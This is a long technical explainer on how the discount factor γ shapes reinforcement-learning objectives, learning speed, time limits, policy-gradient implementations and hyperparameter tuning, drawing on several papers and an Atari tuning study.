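| 0.7 | 0.00066 | 0.000071 |
| 0.99 | 7.6 | 0.0023 |

At γ = 0.5, this one unlikely accident matters about 30 times as much as the goal, so the agent does better to climb higher. The two extra steps reduce the goal's value by three quarters, but that value was already almost zero. At γ = 0.7, the accident matters about a tenth as much as the goal, but gusts could also hit on many other pairs of steps, and earlier falls matter more. At γ = 0.99, the remaining risk is so small that the agent would lose more from the delay of climbing higher than it would gain in safety.

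If the reward came first and the harm later, a low γ would instead make the agent take more risks. A low γ makes an agent neglect outcomes far in the future, and whether that looks cautious or reckless depends on the task.

The best γ can also be an intermediate value. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, found this in a small grid where wind pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time and the agent can take a detour to avoid a penalty. They judged policies by the undiscounted reward collected in 12 steps.

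### Does a lower γ make learning faster?

The similar learning speeds in WindyCliff are surprising because algorithms such as Q-learning and value iteration are usually thought to converge faster when γ is lower (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*).

A theorem supports this for value iteration, an algorithm that is given the transition probabilities and repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes at most 10 sweeps at γ = 0.5, 20 at γ = 0.7 and 688 at γ = 0.99. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, trace the result to Ronald Howard's work in 1960 and note that the bound is exact in the worst case.

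The theorem is consistent with the experiment because it concerns the accuracy of the values, not whether the agent chooses the right actions. If value iteration starts with all values at zero in WindyCliff, information about the goal spreads back one move per sweep, so it takes more than 20 sweeps to reach the start, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.5, the error has shrunk a thousandfold after 10 sweeps, but the value of the start does not yet reflect the goal. This omission adds little error because the goal's discounted value from the start is so small.

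An agent can also choose the right actions long before its value estimates are accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example of this about when to replace an engine.

In the survey's calculation, value iteration has the optimal policy from the second sweep onwards, when the values are still far from their final level. Mustafin and colleagues show that value iteration is also often faster than the theorem suggests if progress is measured by the gap between the largest and smallest errors. This gap ignores any error that all states share, which doesn't affect which action looks best. If there is a single optimal policy and it always leads into the same group of recurring states, the gap shrinks faster than by a factor of γ per sweep, and it keeps shrinking at a steady rate even as γ approaches 1.

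Q-learning also has to find the goal by trial and error, and γ probably has little influence on how long that takes. The speeds may also be similar because the goal in WindyCliff gives a reward only once, so a high γ doesn't create a large shared offset like the one in the three-state loop. Finally, Zhou and colleagues compared each agent with the best path for its own γ, so the agents with a low γ had a longer path to learn.

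The result may not carry over to agents that use an approximation instead of a table. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this with a chain of 50 states in which going left is best at every γ. They updated every state and action in turn to rule out differences in exploration. With a table, learning worked well at every γ. When neighbouring states shared parts of their estimates, performance collapsed below a certain γ, and this threshold rose as more states shared an estimate.

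They first suspected that a low γ made the differences between good and bad actions too small, but multiplying all the rewards by 100 did not help. They concluded that the problem was how much these differences vary from state to state. At γ = 0.5, for example, a reward 40 steps away counts about a trillion times less than one next to the agent. An approximation that fits the large differences near the reward can easily misjudge the tiny ones far from it. So a low γ can make learning harder even when it doesn't change the best policy.

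### Why resets leave the best policy alone

In WindyCliff, the training program doesn't update any values when it resets the agent. Every update still comes from an ordinary move, with the reward and next state that the environment produced, so the Q-table settles at the same values as it would without resets. Resets change how often the agent visits each cell, but this doesn't affect the final values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every cell.

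Resets help because Q-learning spreads information back from the goal one move at a time. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the value of the last move changes, and later visits spread the information further back. If the agent wandered before reaching the goal, the information has to spread back along a winding path. Resets cut the wandering short, so successful attempts tend to be more direct.

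Zhou and colleagues showed that this benefit does not depend on finding the goal sooner. On a windless 60-by-60 grid, resets made a randomly moving agent take longer to find the goal, but Q-learning agents that explored on 10% or 50% of their steps still learned the best route faster with a suitable reset rate. At 90% exploration, resets did more harm than good.

Too many resets can also prevent learning. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Zhou and colleagues made the valley harder to escape and rewarded the car only at the top. A moderate reset rate helped, but a very high one kept interrupting the car before it built up enough speed. The best policy was still the same, but the agent was less likely to find it.

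It would be different if the program treated each reset as the end of the task. It would then update the last move as if no rewards could follow. With a reset probability of ρ (rho) per step, the average update would aim for

r + γ(1−ρ) max Q(s′, a′)

Treating random resets as terminal, when they occur with probability ρ per step, is the same as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ρ). With γ = 0.98 and ρ = 0.003, the effective horizon would fall from 50 steps to about 44, so the reset rate would change the agent's objective.

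### Time limits that count as endings

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent can start again somewhere else. The programmer then has to decide how to treat the last step. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the task could go on forever. Each state is worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100. If the algorithm estimates the future after the last step, the target for that step is

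1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

If the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, the target is just 1.

An agent that doesn't observe how much time is left can't tell the last step from any other, so it learns a value that mixes the two. In a task with a single state and a limit of 50 steps, one update in 50 leaves out future rewards, and the value settles at about 34 instead of 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it settles at about 91. The time limit shortens the agent's effective horizon even though γ is still set to 0.99.

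Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a time limit can change the policy an agent learns. In one experiment, they trained Q-learning agents with γ = 0.99 from random starting positions in a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

The agent that treated the time limit as an ending learned to go to the nearest reward. Away from the rewards, a third of its updates left out future rewards, so it behaved as if γ were two thirds of 0.99, or 0.66. This gives a cell four moves from the larger reward a value of about 12, compared with about 45 if every update includes future rewards. A cell next to the smaller reward has a value of 19 in both cases. An agent one move from the smaller reward and four from the larger would therefore choose the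 smaller. When Pardo and colleagues changed the algorithm to estimate future rewards at the time limit, the agent learned to go to the larger reward.

They found similar effects in simulated robots trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns a policy with a neural network. Two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, had to move forward without falling. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, but tests could last a million. Agents that estimated the rewards still to come when an episode reached its time limit did much better in these tests. One such agent, trained on Hopper with episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The advantage was also large in a task where the agent pushed a cube to one target after another, with 50 steps per episode in training and 1,000 in testing.

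Another experiment used experience replay, in which an agent stores past moves and learns from them again later. Earlier researchers had found that a large store could badly slow learning in a grid with a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem, then had the agent estimate the rewards it would have received if the episode had continued past the limit. Learning became much faster, and the size of the store hardly mattered. They attributed the problem to the agent reaching the time limit in different places as its behaviour changes, which makes old records of where episodes ended misleading.

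Sometimes the deadline is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues gave an example in which an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't learn this, and its best option is never to jump. In such tasks the algorithm should treat the limit as an ending, but the agent also needs to see the remaining time. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper this information and a real limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance, but it would have fallen over if the episode had continued.

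The same question comes up whenever a program cuts an episode short, for example when the player loses a life in an Atari game. If rewards could still follow but the algorithm counts them as zero, the cut-off is an objective setting.

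## Training with a lower discount factor than the one used for scoring

Researchers often score an agent with one discount factor and train it with a lower one. On MuJoCo, a widely used simulator for robots, the score is usually the sum of rewards over up to 1,000 steps, so the evaluation discount is 1. The usual training discount is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. If the evaluation discount defines the goal, the training discount is just a means of reaching it, and an engineer can tune it like a learning rate, by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best.

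The best argument for training with a lower discount factor is that agents with little data can earn more reward in the long run by planning less far ahead.

### A machine that might break

Suppose an agent can either take a single reward of 12 or start a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. The machine breaks with probability 1/10 after each reward. With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2, so the agent should take the 12.

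The agent doesn't know how often the machine breaks. It has watched two payments and the machine survived both, which happens 81% of the time. If the agent estimates the breakage rate from this record alone, it plans as if the machine never breaks. With a training discount of 0.99, it values the machine at 100 and makes the wrong choice. With a training discount of 0.5, it values the machine at 2 and takes the 12. Any training discount below about 0.917 leads to the right choice.

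The error in the breakdown probability compounds with every step the agent plans ahead. At a discount factor of 0.5, it has little effect on the machine's estimated value, which is 2 compared with a true value of 1.8.

If the single reward is instead 5, the machine is the better choice, but an agent with a training discount of 0.5 takes the 5 no matter how much data it has. Even an agent that knows the breakdown probability exactly needs a training discount above 0.889 to choose the machine.

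### A bound with two parts

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues proved a theorem about this trade-off. Their agent observes n outcomes of every action in every state and uses them to estimate the transition probabilities. It then computes the best policy for this estimated model, using the training discount γ. The planning loss is how far this policy falls short of the best one in the real task, measured at the evaluation discount and from the state where the shortfall is largest.

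The bound is easiest to read in terms of effective horizons. Let H be the training horizon, 1/(1−γ), and let H_eval be the evaluation horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1−δ

planning loss ≤ R(H_eval − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that are optimal at the training discount factor for at least one set of transition probabilities.

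The term before the plus sign bounds the loss from short-sightedness. Training with γ instead of γ_eval lowers the weighted reward at step t by at most R(γ_eval^t − γ^t). Summing this over all steps gives R(H_eval − H), which grows as the training discount factor γ falls.

The rest of the bound is the loss caused by an inaccurate model, and it shrinks as the training discount falls. For any fixed policy, the agent estimates the value of what follows an action by averaging n samples, each between 0 and RH. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a limit on the error that is proportional to 1/√n. The logarithm appears because the limit has to hold for every state, action and candidate policy at once. The same error can recur at each step of the plan, which adds another factor of H. The bound is doubled because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate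 the best one.

Lowering γ also reduces N, the number of candidate policies. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so N is 1 unless there are ties. Jiang and colleagues proved that raising γ never removes a candidate, using a slower version of the task. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if the task is changed so that the agent stays where it is eight times out of nine, whatever it does. Every policy in the slower task at γ = 0.9 is worth exactly five times what it was worth in the original at γ = 0.5, so the policies rank in the same order. For γ close enough to 1, nearly every policy is a candidate, provided that the highest reward is unavailable in at least one state.

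In other branches of machine learning, a model with too much freedom overfits, meaning it fits chance patterns in a small dataset. A high γ gives a planner this kind of freedom.

With N fixed at its largest possible value, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, so it doubles when the agent has four times as much data. But the bound is far too loose for choosing γ in practice. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the agent would need about 11,000 observations of each action in each state before γ = 0.9 minimised the bound. Even then, with an evaluation discount of 0.99, the bound would only limit the loss to 95R, and no policy can lose more than 100R anyway.

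### What happened on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. For each task, they generated 1,000 datasets of 5 runs, and as many of 10, 20 and 50 runs, with ten random steps per run. The agent estimated both the rewards and the transition probabilities. They compared 11 training discounts from 0 to 0.99, using an evaluation discount of 0.99.

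The best training discount rose with the amount of data. Averaged over all tasks, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. Fifty runs provide an average of 25 observations per state-action pair, and with so few, choosing γ by the bound would give γ = 0. The theory is therefore right about the direction, but the horizon it implies is too short. The pattern also held within almost every individual task.

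These tasks probably favour short horizons because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, so its effects fade quickly. In a long corridor like Denis's, with the larger reward at the far end, a training discount of 0.6 would fail with any amount of data. In a follow-up paper, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

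A model can also be inaccurate because the agent has too little time to compute. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a search method that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on the benchmark task RockSample. They let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision. An intermediate search depth scored best at all three settings, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

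They suggest using cross-validation to choose γ without knowing the real task. The engineer splits the data into three parts, computes a policy from two of them, and scores it at the evaluation discount in a model built from the third. Each part serves once as the test set. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, while fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some size. However, a model built from a few observations contains less randomness than the real task and can give a short-sighted policy too high a score. Some automatic tuners also choose γ by its effect on a separate score.

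### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation, a common remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty for large or complicated estimates. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* shows that lowering γ has the same effect as adding such a penalty in temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning and SARSA.

Take the simplest case, in which an agent follows a fixed policy and estimates the value of each state. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it changes V(s) by

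η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is the learning rate. Taking γ/γ_eval outside the bracket gives

η(γ/γ_eval) [(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V(s)]

Updating V(s) with the lower discount is equivalent to updating it with the evaluation discount, but with a slightly lower learning rate, slightly larger rewards and an extra term. This term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty on the square of V(s) would. If the evaluation discount is 0.99 and the training discount is 0.9, the rewards are 10% larger and the pull is 10% of V(s).

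A lower γ regularises a state's estimate only when that state appears in the data, so rarely visited states get the least regularisation even though their estimates are the least reliable. The researchers therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and found this in experiments on small random grids. They also found that a lower γ helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, because a short record then represents the whole grid poorly. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters worked about as well as a lower γ in these grids.

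They then trained simulated robots in MuJoCo with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by total reward. With all 200,000 steps, a training discount factor of about 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, though the results differed a lot between robots.

Training with a lower γ still changes the problem the agent solves. It pulls the agent's value estimates towards zero however much data there is, so even with unlimited data the agent learns the values for its training discount. This deliberate bias is worth accepting while it prevents larger errors from scarce data. An engineer who collects ten times as much data should therefore choose γ again. Protecting against a flawed reward is a separate reason to use a short horizon, and it still applies with more data.

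### The gap between discounted and total reward

In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, there is another reason to accept this bias, because learning can become unstable when γ is too high. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents on Hopper, the one-legged robot, with γ between 0.9 and 1, and scored them by total reward. The best agents used a γ of about 0.99. Lower values made agents plan over too short a horizon, and higher values made learning unstable. The same trade-off appeared in the 2025 study of agents that control a genetic algorithm.

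Training with a lower discount factor can lead the agent to a worse policy. In a small grid that Tessler and Mannor built, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, but only −0.5 for a step in a puddle. The best policy has a total reward of −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle until time runs out, for a total of −11.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ can fail to make the training and scoring objectives agree when the agent can return to earlier states. In their example, moving from X to Y gives a reward of −1. From Y the agent can leave the task, for another −1, or go back to X for a reward c slightly below 1. Each lap loses 1 − c, so circling forever loses an unlimited amount, and an agent that maximises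 total reward should leave.

Yin and colleagues set c equal to γ. A lap from Y then gives a reward of γ immediately and −1 one step later, which is discounted to −γ, so the lap is worth zero. Leaving is worth −1, so an agent that maximizes discounted return keeps circling at every γ below 1.

This result depends on a reward that changes with γ. If c is fixed at 0.9, the agent leaves when γ exceeds about 0.966. If c is fixed at 0.99, γ has to exceed about 0.997. Each version of this task therefore has a γ that is high enough, as with the Blackwell threshold, but no single γ is high enough for all versions.

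Yin and colleagues also derive a general upper bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by maximising discounted reward. Part of the bound is proportional to 1−γ times the length of the longest possible episode, and better optimisation doesn't reduce this part. When the agent can circle forever, the bound is infinite and so guarantees nothing, but the actual loss may still be small.

### Repairing the rewards

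Yin and colleagues suggest changing the value the algorithm assigns to the end of an episode, which is normally zero. In the example with X and Y, an end value of 2/γ makes leaving from Y worth 1, so the agent leaves.

Assigning the wrong value to the end of an episode can reverse the agent's goal. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step until the pole falls. At γ = 0.99, balancing forever gives a discounted return of 100. When Yin and colleagues set the end value to 100.1, an agent trained with A2C, a common policy-learning algorithm, learned to end the episode within ten steps. With an end value of zero, it learned to keep the pole up until the 500-step limit. The end value therefore helps define the objective, though few people would think to report it.

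Their other method rewrites the rewards in recorded episodes. It ranks the episodes by total reward, assigns them discounted returns in the same order, and spreads the necessary correction evenly over each episode's rewards. At γ = 0.97 this improved results on two robot tasks and two versions of a lunar-lander task. It also helped in robot tasks with episodes of up to 8,000 steps, where training at γ = 0.999 had gone badly. However, the correction depends on the whole episode, so the same move can earn different rewards in different recordings. In tasks with a lot of chance, the method also credits episodes for good luck.

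Tessler and Mannor's method, reward tweaking, trains a second model to produce substitute rewards. The aim is that an agent maximising the discounted sum of the substitutes will also maximise the undiscounted total of the real rewards. Such substitutes always exist for episodes of limited length if γ is above zero, because dividing the real reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discount. But at γ = 0.9 this division would multiply a reward at step 100 by almost 38,000 and bring back the difficulties that discounting was supposed to avoid.

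Reward tweaking instead learns substitute rewards by comparing pairs of recorded episodes, or pieces of them. It adjusts the substitute rewards until the episode or piece with the higher real total also has the higher discounted sum of substitute rewards. The agent then trains on the adjusted rewards and produces more episodes, and the cycle repeats. On Hopper, this improved the agent's total reward at training discounts up to and including 0.99, but training remained unstable above that.

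### Expanding one discount factor in terms of another

In *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) correct the value estimates without changing the rewards. They start with values at a low discount factor γ, which are easier to learn, and add a series of corrections that lead to the values at a higher one, γ′.

The agent computes the first correction by treating (γ′ − γ) times the value of each next state as a reward and summing these rewards, discounted by the lower factor, γ. It computes each later correction the same way, using the previous correction in place of the value. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999. The value is 100 under γ and 1,000 under γ′. The first three corrections add 90, 81 and 72.9 to the initial 100, and the total approaches 1,000 as more are added.

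Each further correction multiplies the largest possible error by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 in this example, so getting within 10% of the target takes 21 corrections. In practice the agent estimates each correction from noisy data, so a long series can do more harm than good. The number of corrections determines how the agent compromises between the two discount factors.

Tang and colleagues added a single correction to PPO, with a weight of 0.01. Across simulated robot tasks, it generally led to faster learning, better final scores or more consistent results. Raising γ alone from 0.99 to 0.999 generally made PPO worse, even though 0.999 matches the 1,000-step evaluation much better. They ran each method with only five random seeds and had to tune the weight carefully, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

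### The missing γ^t

In much of the code that people run, the training discount factor may not define any objective, unlike in the cases above, where it defined the wrong one.

PPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods. They store the policy as a set of parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly move θ in a direction that should increase the return. The direction of steepest increase is the gradient. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, it is the average of

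Σ γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The last factor is the change in θ that makes action a_t more likely, and Q scales that change. Discounting appears twice, once inside Q, where it reduces rewards that come long after the action, and once as γ^t, which reduces the influence of actions late in the episode.

Common implementations keep the discount inside Q but leave out γ^t, because it would shrink the influence of later actions. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would have less than 1% of the influence of the first, so a robot would learn very slowly how to behave in the second half of an episode.

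Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that without γ^t, the update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two decisions, each with its own parameter. The agent earns 1 if it chooses "continue" both times, and 0 otherwise. If the updates followed the gradient of some smooth objective, the effect of the second parameter on the update to the first would equal the effect of the first parameter on the update to the second. Here the former is γ times the latter, so no such objective exists when γ is below 1.

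The agent in this example still learns to continue both times when γ is above zero, since both updates push in the right direction, so an update can be useful without being a gradient. But Nota and Thomas also built a task in which this kind of update leads to the worst possible policy. In that task, the agent has two actions and a single parameter, so it must use the same probabilities in every state. The table shows the rewards at the two decisions and the later reward that follows from the second.

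| Action | First decision | Second decision | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | +100 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | −100 |

Always choosing action 1 gives the highest total reward, 99, and action 1 also gives the higher immediate reward at the first decision. With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only that decision, so the agent learns to choose action 1. Without the γ^t factor, the gradient counts both decisions equally. Action 2 gives the higher immediate reward at the second decision, by twice the margin, so the agent learns to choose action 2 and ends with a total of −99.

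A γ of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for a γ of 0.99 in longer tasks. States also often share parameters in practice, because a neural network uses the same weights for every state.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the explicit γ^t weighting, and only one of the original papers mentioned this. Two papers contained false statements about which gradient they used. In a revision from October 2026, Nota and Thomas stress that their proof covers a plain update, summed over an episode that the current policy generated. The proof does not automatically apply to PPO, which optimises a temporary objective on each batch of data, or to other algorithms that reuse old experience or add a reward for randomness.

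### Why the incorrect update often works

The update makes more sense as an approximation to the gradient of the total reward. The expected total reward of an episode equals the discounted value of its first state plus (1−γ) times the sum of the discounted values of the later states. For an episode with rewards of 3 and then 5, this is (3 + 5γ) + (1−γ)5 = 8 for every γ.

A change in the policy affects this sum by changing the values of the states and by changing which states the agent visits. Tang and colleagues show that the update without γ^t captures only the effect on the values, and they call it a partial gradient of the total reward. In the table above, the omitted effect on visits is decisive because action 2 leads to the state with the −100.

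Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, used the same split to show that the error is at most proportional to 1−γ. This bound is tighter at 0.99 than at 0.9, but its constant can be large because it grows with the number of states and the largest possible total reward. Nota also proved that the error stops mattering in the long run if γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks. Training then settles where the gradient of the total reward is zero, which can be a local optimum rather than the best policy.

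If the discount factor γ is fixed below 1, more training does not remove the error it causes. The choice of γ can affect which policy the agent learns even when that policy does not maximise any objective.

### Tasks that never end

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. It concerns continuing tasks in which the agent must approximate because it can't store a separate action for every state.

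When an agent has a table with a separate entry for every state, some policy is best from every state, so there is no need to say which states matter most. An agent that has to approximate may not be able to represent that policy. Suppose an agent alternates between a left room and a right room that look the same to it, so it must always press the same button. The red button gives a reward of 3 in the left room and 0 in the right, while the blue button gives 0 in the left room and 2 in the right. At γ = 0.5, always pressing red has a discounted value of 4 starting from the left room and 2 from the right, and always pressing blue has a value of about 1.33 from the left and 2.67 from the right. Red is therefore better from the left room and blue is better from the right.

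| Button | Value from the left room | Value from the right room | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Blue | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

Red is better from the left room and blue is better from the right room. The discounted values alone don't determine which policy is best, because someone also has to decide how much weight each room gets.

Weighting the rooms by how often the agent visits them gives red a score of 3 and blue a score of 2. As in *Reward Centering*, this weighting ranks policies by their average reward, whatever γ is. Naik, Shariff and colleagues conclude that average reward is the proper objective for such tasks, because it always ranks the policies that the agent can represent.

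One reply is that weighting the states by where the agent starts gives a well-defined discounted objective. If the agent always starts in the right room and γ is 0.5, blue is best. But then a single first step determines how the agent behaves forever. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls this dependence on the starting state undesirable in continuing tasks. The reply is more convincing for tasks that end, because every episode begins from some set of starting states.

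Another reply is to raise γ. In the example, once γ exceeds 2/3, red is better from both rooms and the disagreement disappears. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* accepts that this often works when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives. But over long horizons, the differences between actions can become too small for a neural network to learn reliably. The paper therefore recommends average-reward methods for continuing tasks, although Naik, Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that many problems in average-reward learning are still open.

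## Automatic tuning of four Atari games, and tuners that set the discount factor

Choosing a training discount γ by trial and error takes many training runs, so engineers often use a program that trains agents with different settings, compares their scores and keeps the best agent. If γ is among the settings, the program is also choosing between goals, and engineers can't tell from the winning score which goal it chose.

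Heinrich and Frosio (2019), in *Metaoptimization on a Distributed System for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a tuner, called HyperTrick, at Nvidia and used it on the Atari games Boxing, Centipede, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They reported that agents with similar scores but different discount factors used clearly different strategies.

### How HyperTrick searched

The agents learned with GA3C, a version of the A3C algorithm that runs on graphics processors. In A3C, a single neural network outputs both the policy and an estimate of each state's value, and the estimates guide the changes to the policy. HyperTrick tuned three settings:

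| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.995, 0.999, 0.9995 or 0.9999 |
| Steps between updates, t_max | 2 to 100 |

With a t_max of 5, the agent adds up five real rewards and uses its value estimate for all later rewards. A larger t_max makes the agent rely less on its estimates, but also makes the sum of real rewards noisier. If the estimates were exact, the real rewards plus the estimate would have the same average total for every t_max, so t_max is a solver setting, like the learning rate.

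For each game, HyperTrick drew 100 random combinations and started a training run, called a worker, for each. A full run had ten phases of 2,500 episodes, or five phases for Pong. The target was to stop a quarter of the remaining workers in each phase. The first half of the workers expected to finish a phase could continue regardless of score. Workers that finished later could continue only if their score was in the top half for that phase. Stopping half of these later workers stops a quarter of the total.

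No worker has to wait for the others, so a machine can start a new run as soon as it stops an old one. This biases the search towards settings that run fast, because a run that finishes early is kept even if its score is poor. Heinrich and Frosio judged this bias unimportant in practice. The four searches completed between 46% and 59% of the phases that 100 full runs would have needed.

Agents tuned with HyperTrick matched or beat the scores of earlier GA3C agents whose settings researchers had found by trial and error. The HyperTrick agents scored 98 in Boxing (against 92), 8,707 in Centipede (against 7,386), 2,112 in Ms. Pac-Man (against 1,978) and 18 in Pong (the same).

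### Similar scores, different play

In Pong, agents with a low γ mostly learned not to lose. They moved somewhat erratically, kept the ball in play and waited for the opponent to make a mistake. Agents with a high γ learned to hit the ball with the edge of the paddle, which put spin on it and won the point some frames later.

In Centipede, every agent learned to fire as fast as possible. A high γ led agents to hide near the edge of the screen, where fewer attacks come, but with a slightly lower γ they stayed in the more exposed centre.

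The other two descriptions are mostly about which agents did best. Short-sighted agents did better in Boxing by hitting the opponent as quickly as they could, while planning further ahead seemed only to give the opponent time to strike back. The best Ms. Pac-Man agents were also short-sighted. They ate nearby pills and escaped ghosts, but tended not to cross the maze for the last few isolated pills.

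Heinrich and Frosio attribute the differences to γ's role in determining which policy is optimal. The timing of the rewards makes this plausible for Pong. A player who misses the ball loses a point soon afterwards, but a winning shot still has to cross the screen. Suppose the lost point comes after 5 steps and the won point after 40. At γ = 0.95, the loss then weighs six times as much as the gain, so a risky shot is rarely worth trying. At γ = 0.995, it weighs only 1.2 times as much. A short horizon would make the agent cautious, as on the windy cliff, because the danger comes before the reward.

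A low γ could also make the agent passive by slowing its learning. At γ = 0.95, a point 40 steps away has 13% of its full weight, so the agent may not learn which shots lead to it. Training the low-γ agents for much longer would help distinguish the two explanations, because passivity caused by the objective would remain.

### How strong the evidence is

Heinrich and Frosio also compared HyperTrick with Hyperband, an older tuner that runs its workers in synchronised rounds and keeps only the best after each round. Both tuners received the same 46 combinations of settings. The table shows the best agent each tuner found.

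| Game | Tuner | Score | γ | Learning rate | t_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Hyperband | 17.5 | 0.95 | 0.0020 | 64 |
| Pong | HyperTrick | 17.8 | 0.995 | 0.00059 | 6 |
| Centipede | Hyperband | 8,521 | 0.9995 | 0.0054 | 72 |
| Centipede | HyperTrick | 8,667 | 0.9999 | 0.00012 | 33 |
| Boxing | Hyperband | 96 | 0.99 | 0.00033 | 13 |
| Boxing | HyperTrick | 95 | 0.99 | 0.00033 | 13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Hyperband | 2,456 | 0.95 | 0.00016 | 73 |
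| Ms. Pac-Man | HyperTrick | 2,243 | 0.95 | 0.00016 | 73 |

In Pong, the two tuners chose effective horizons of 20 and 200 steps and scored almost the same. Both had the same candidates to choose from, so chance in training probably decided which horizon each one chose. Either tuner would have produced a good Pong agent with a nearly arbitrary γ. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tuners chose identical settings but their scores differed by more than 9%, which gives an idea of how much chance affects the results.

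The table can't show that γ caused the different styles of play. The two Pong winners also differ in learning rate and t_max, and the descriptions of play refer to short-sighted and far-sighted agents in general, not these two. Heinrich and Frosio don't say how many agents they watched, and they didn't measure features of play such as rally length or the agent's position on the screen. An observer who knew each agent's γ could easily have seen what the theory predicts.

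According to the text, the best Ms. Pac-Man agents had γ below 0.9, but 0.9 was the lowest value HyperTrick could draw, and both winners in the table have 0.95. The figure in the text may be a mistake, and 0.95 is still short-sighted compared with the usual 0.99. In Boxing, both tuners selected 0.99, although the text describes short-sighted agents as better there.

The study is therefore a good illustration of what the theory already implies, but a weak measurement. A stronger test would fix the learning rate and t_max, train several agents at each γ with different random seeds, and have someone count rallies and edge shots without knowing each agent's γ.

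### Whether the learning rate also changes how an agent plays

Heinrich and Frosio contrast γ with the learning rate, which they say affects only how fast and stably the agent approaches the optimal policy. They report that agents with different learning rates did not differ significantly in their policies, but they give this result in one sentence, without data.

Elsewhere they write that a small learning rate limits an agent's ability to escape local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. An agent stuck in one has a different policy from an agent that escaped, and usually a lower score. The claim is therefore easier to defend if it covers only agents with similar scores.

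Even then, it does not always hold. Suppose each episode is a single press of one of two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 9. Button B gives 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so both average 9. A Q-learning agent explores on 10% of its presses and otherwise chooses the button with the higher estimated value.

With a learning rate of 1, the agent's estimate for B equals the last reward it got from B. It presses B 95% of the time after a reward of 10, but after a reward of 0 it presses B only when exploring, 5% of the time. In the long run, it presses B on about 34% of steps.

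With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate averages over many payments, and only about half of the updates leave it above 9. The agent rarely presses B while the estimate is too low, so low estimates last about 19 times as long as high ones. As a result, the agent presses B on about 10% of steps. The other agent gambles more than three times as often, although both earn 9 per press on average.

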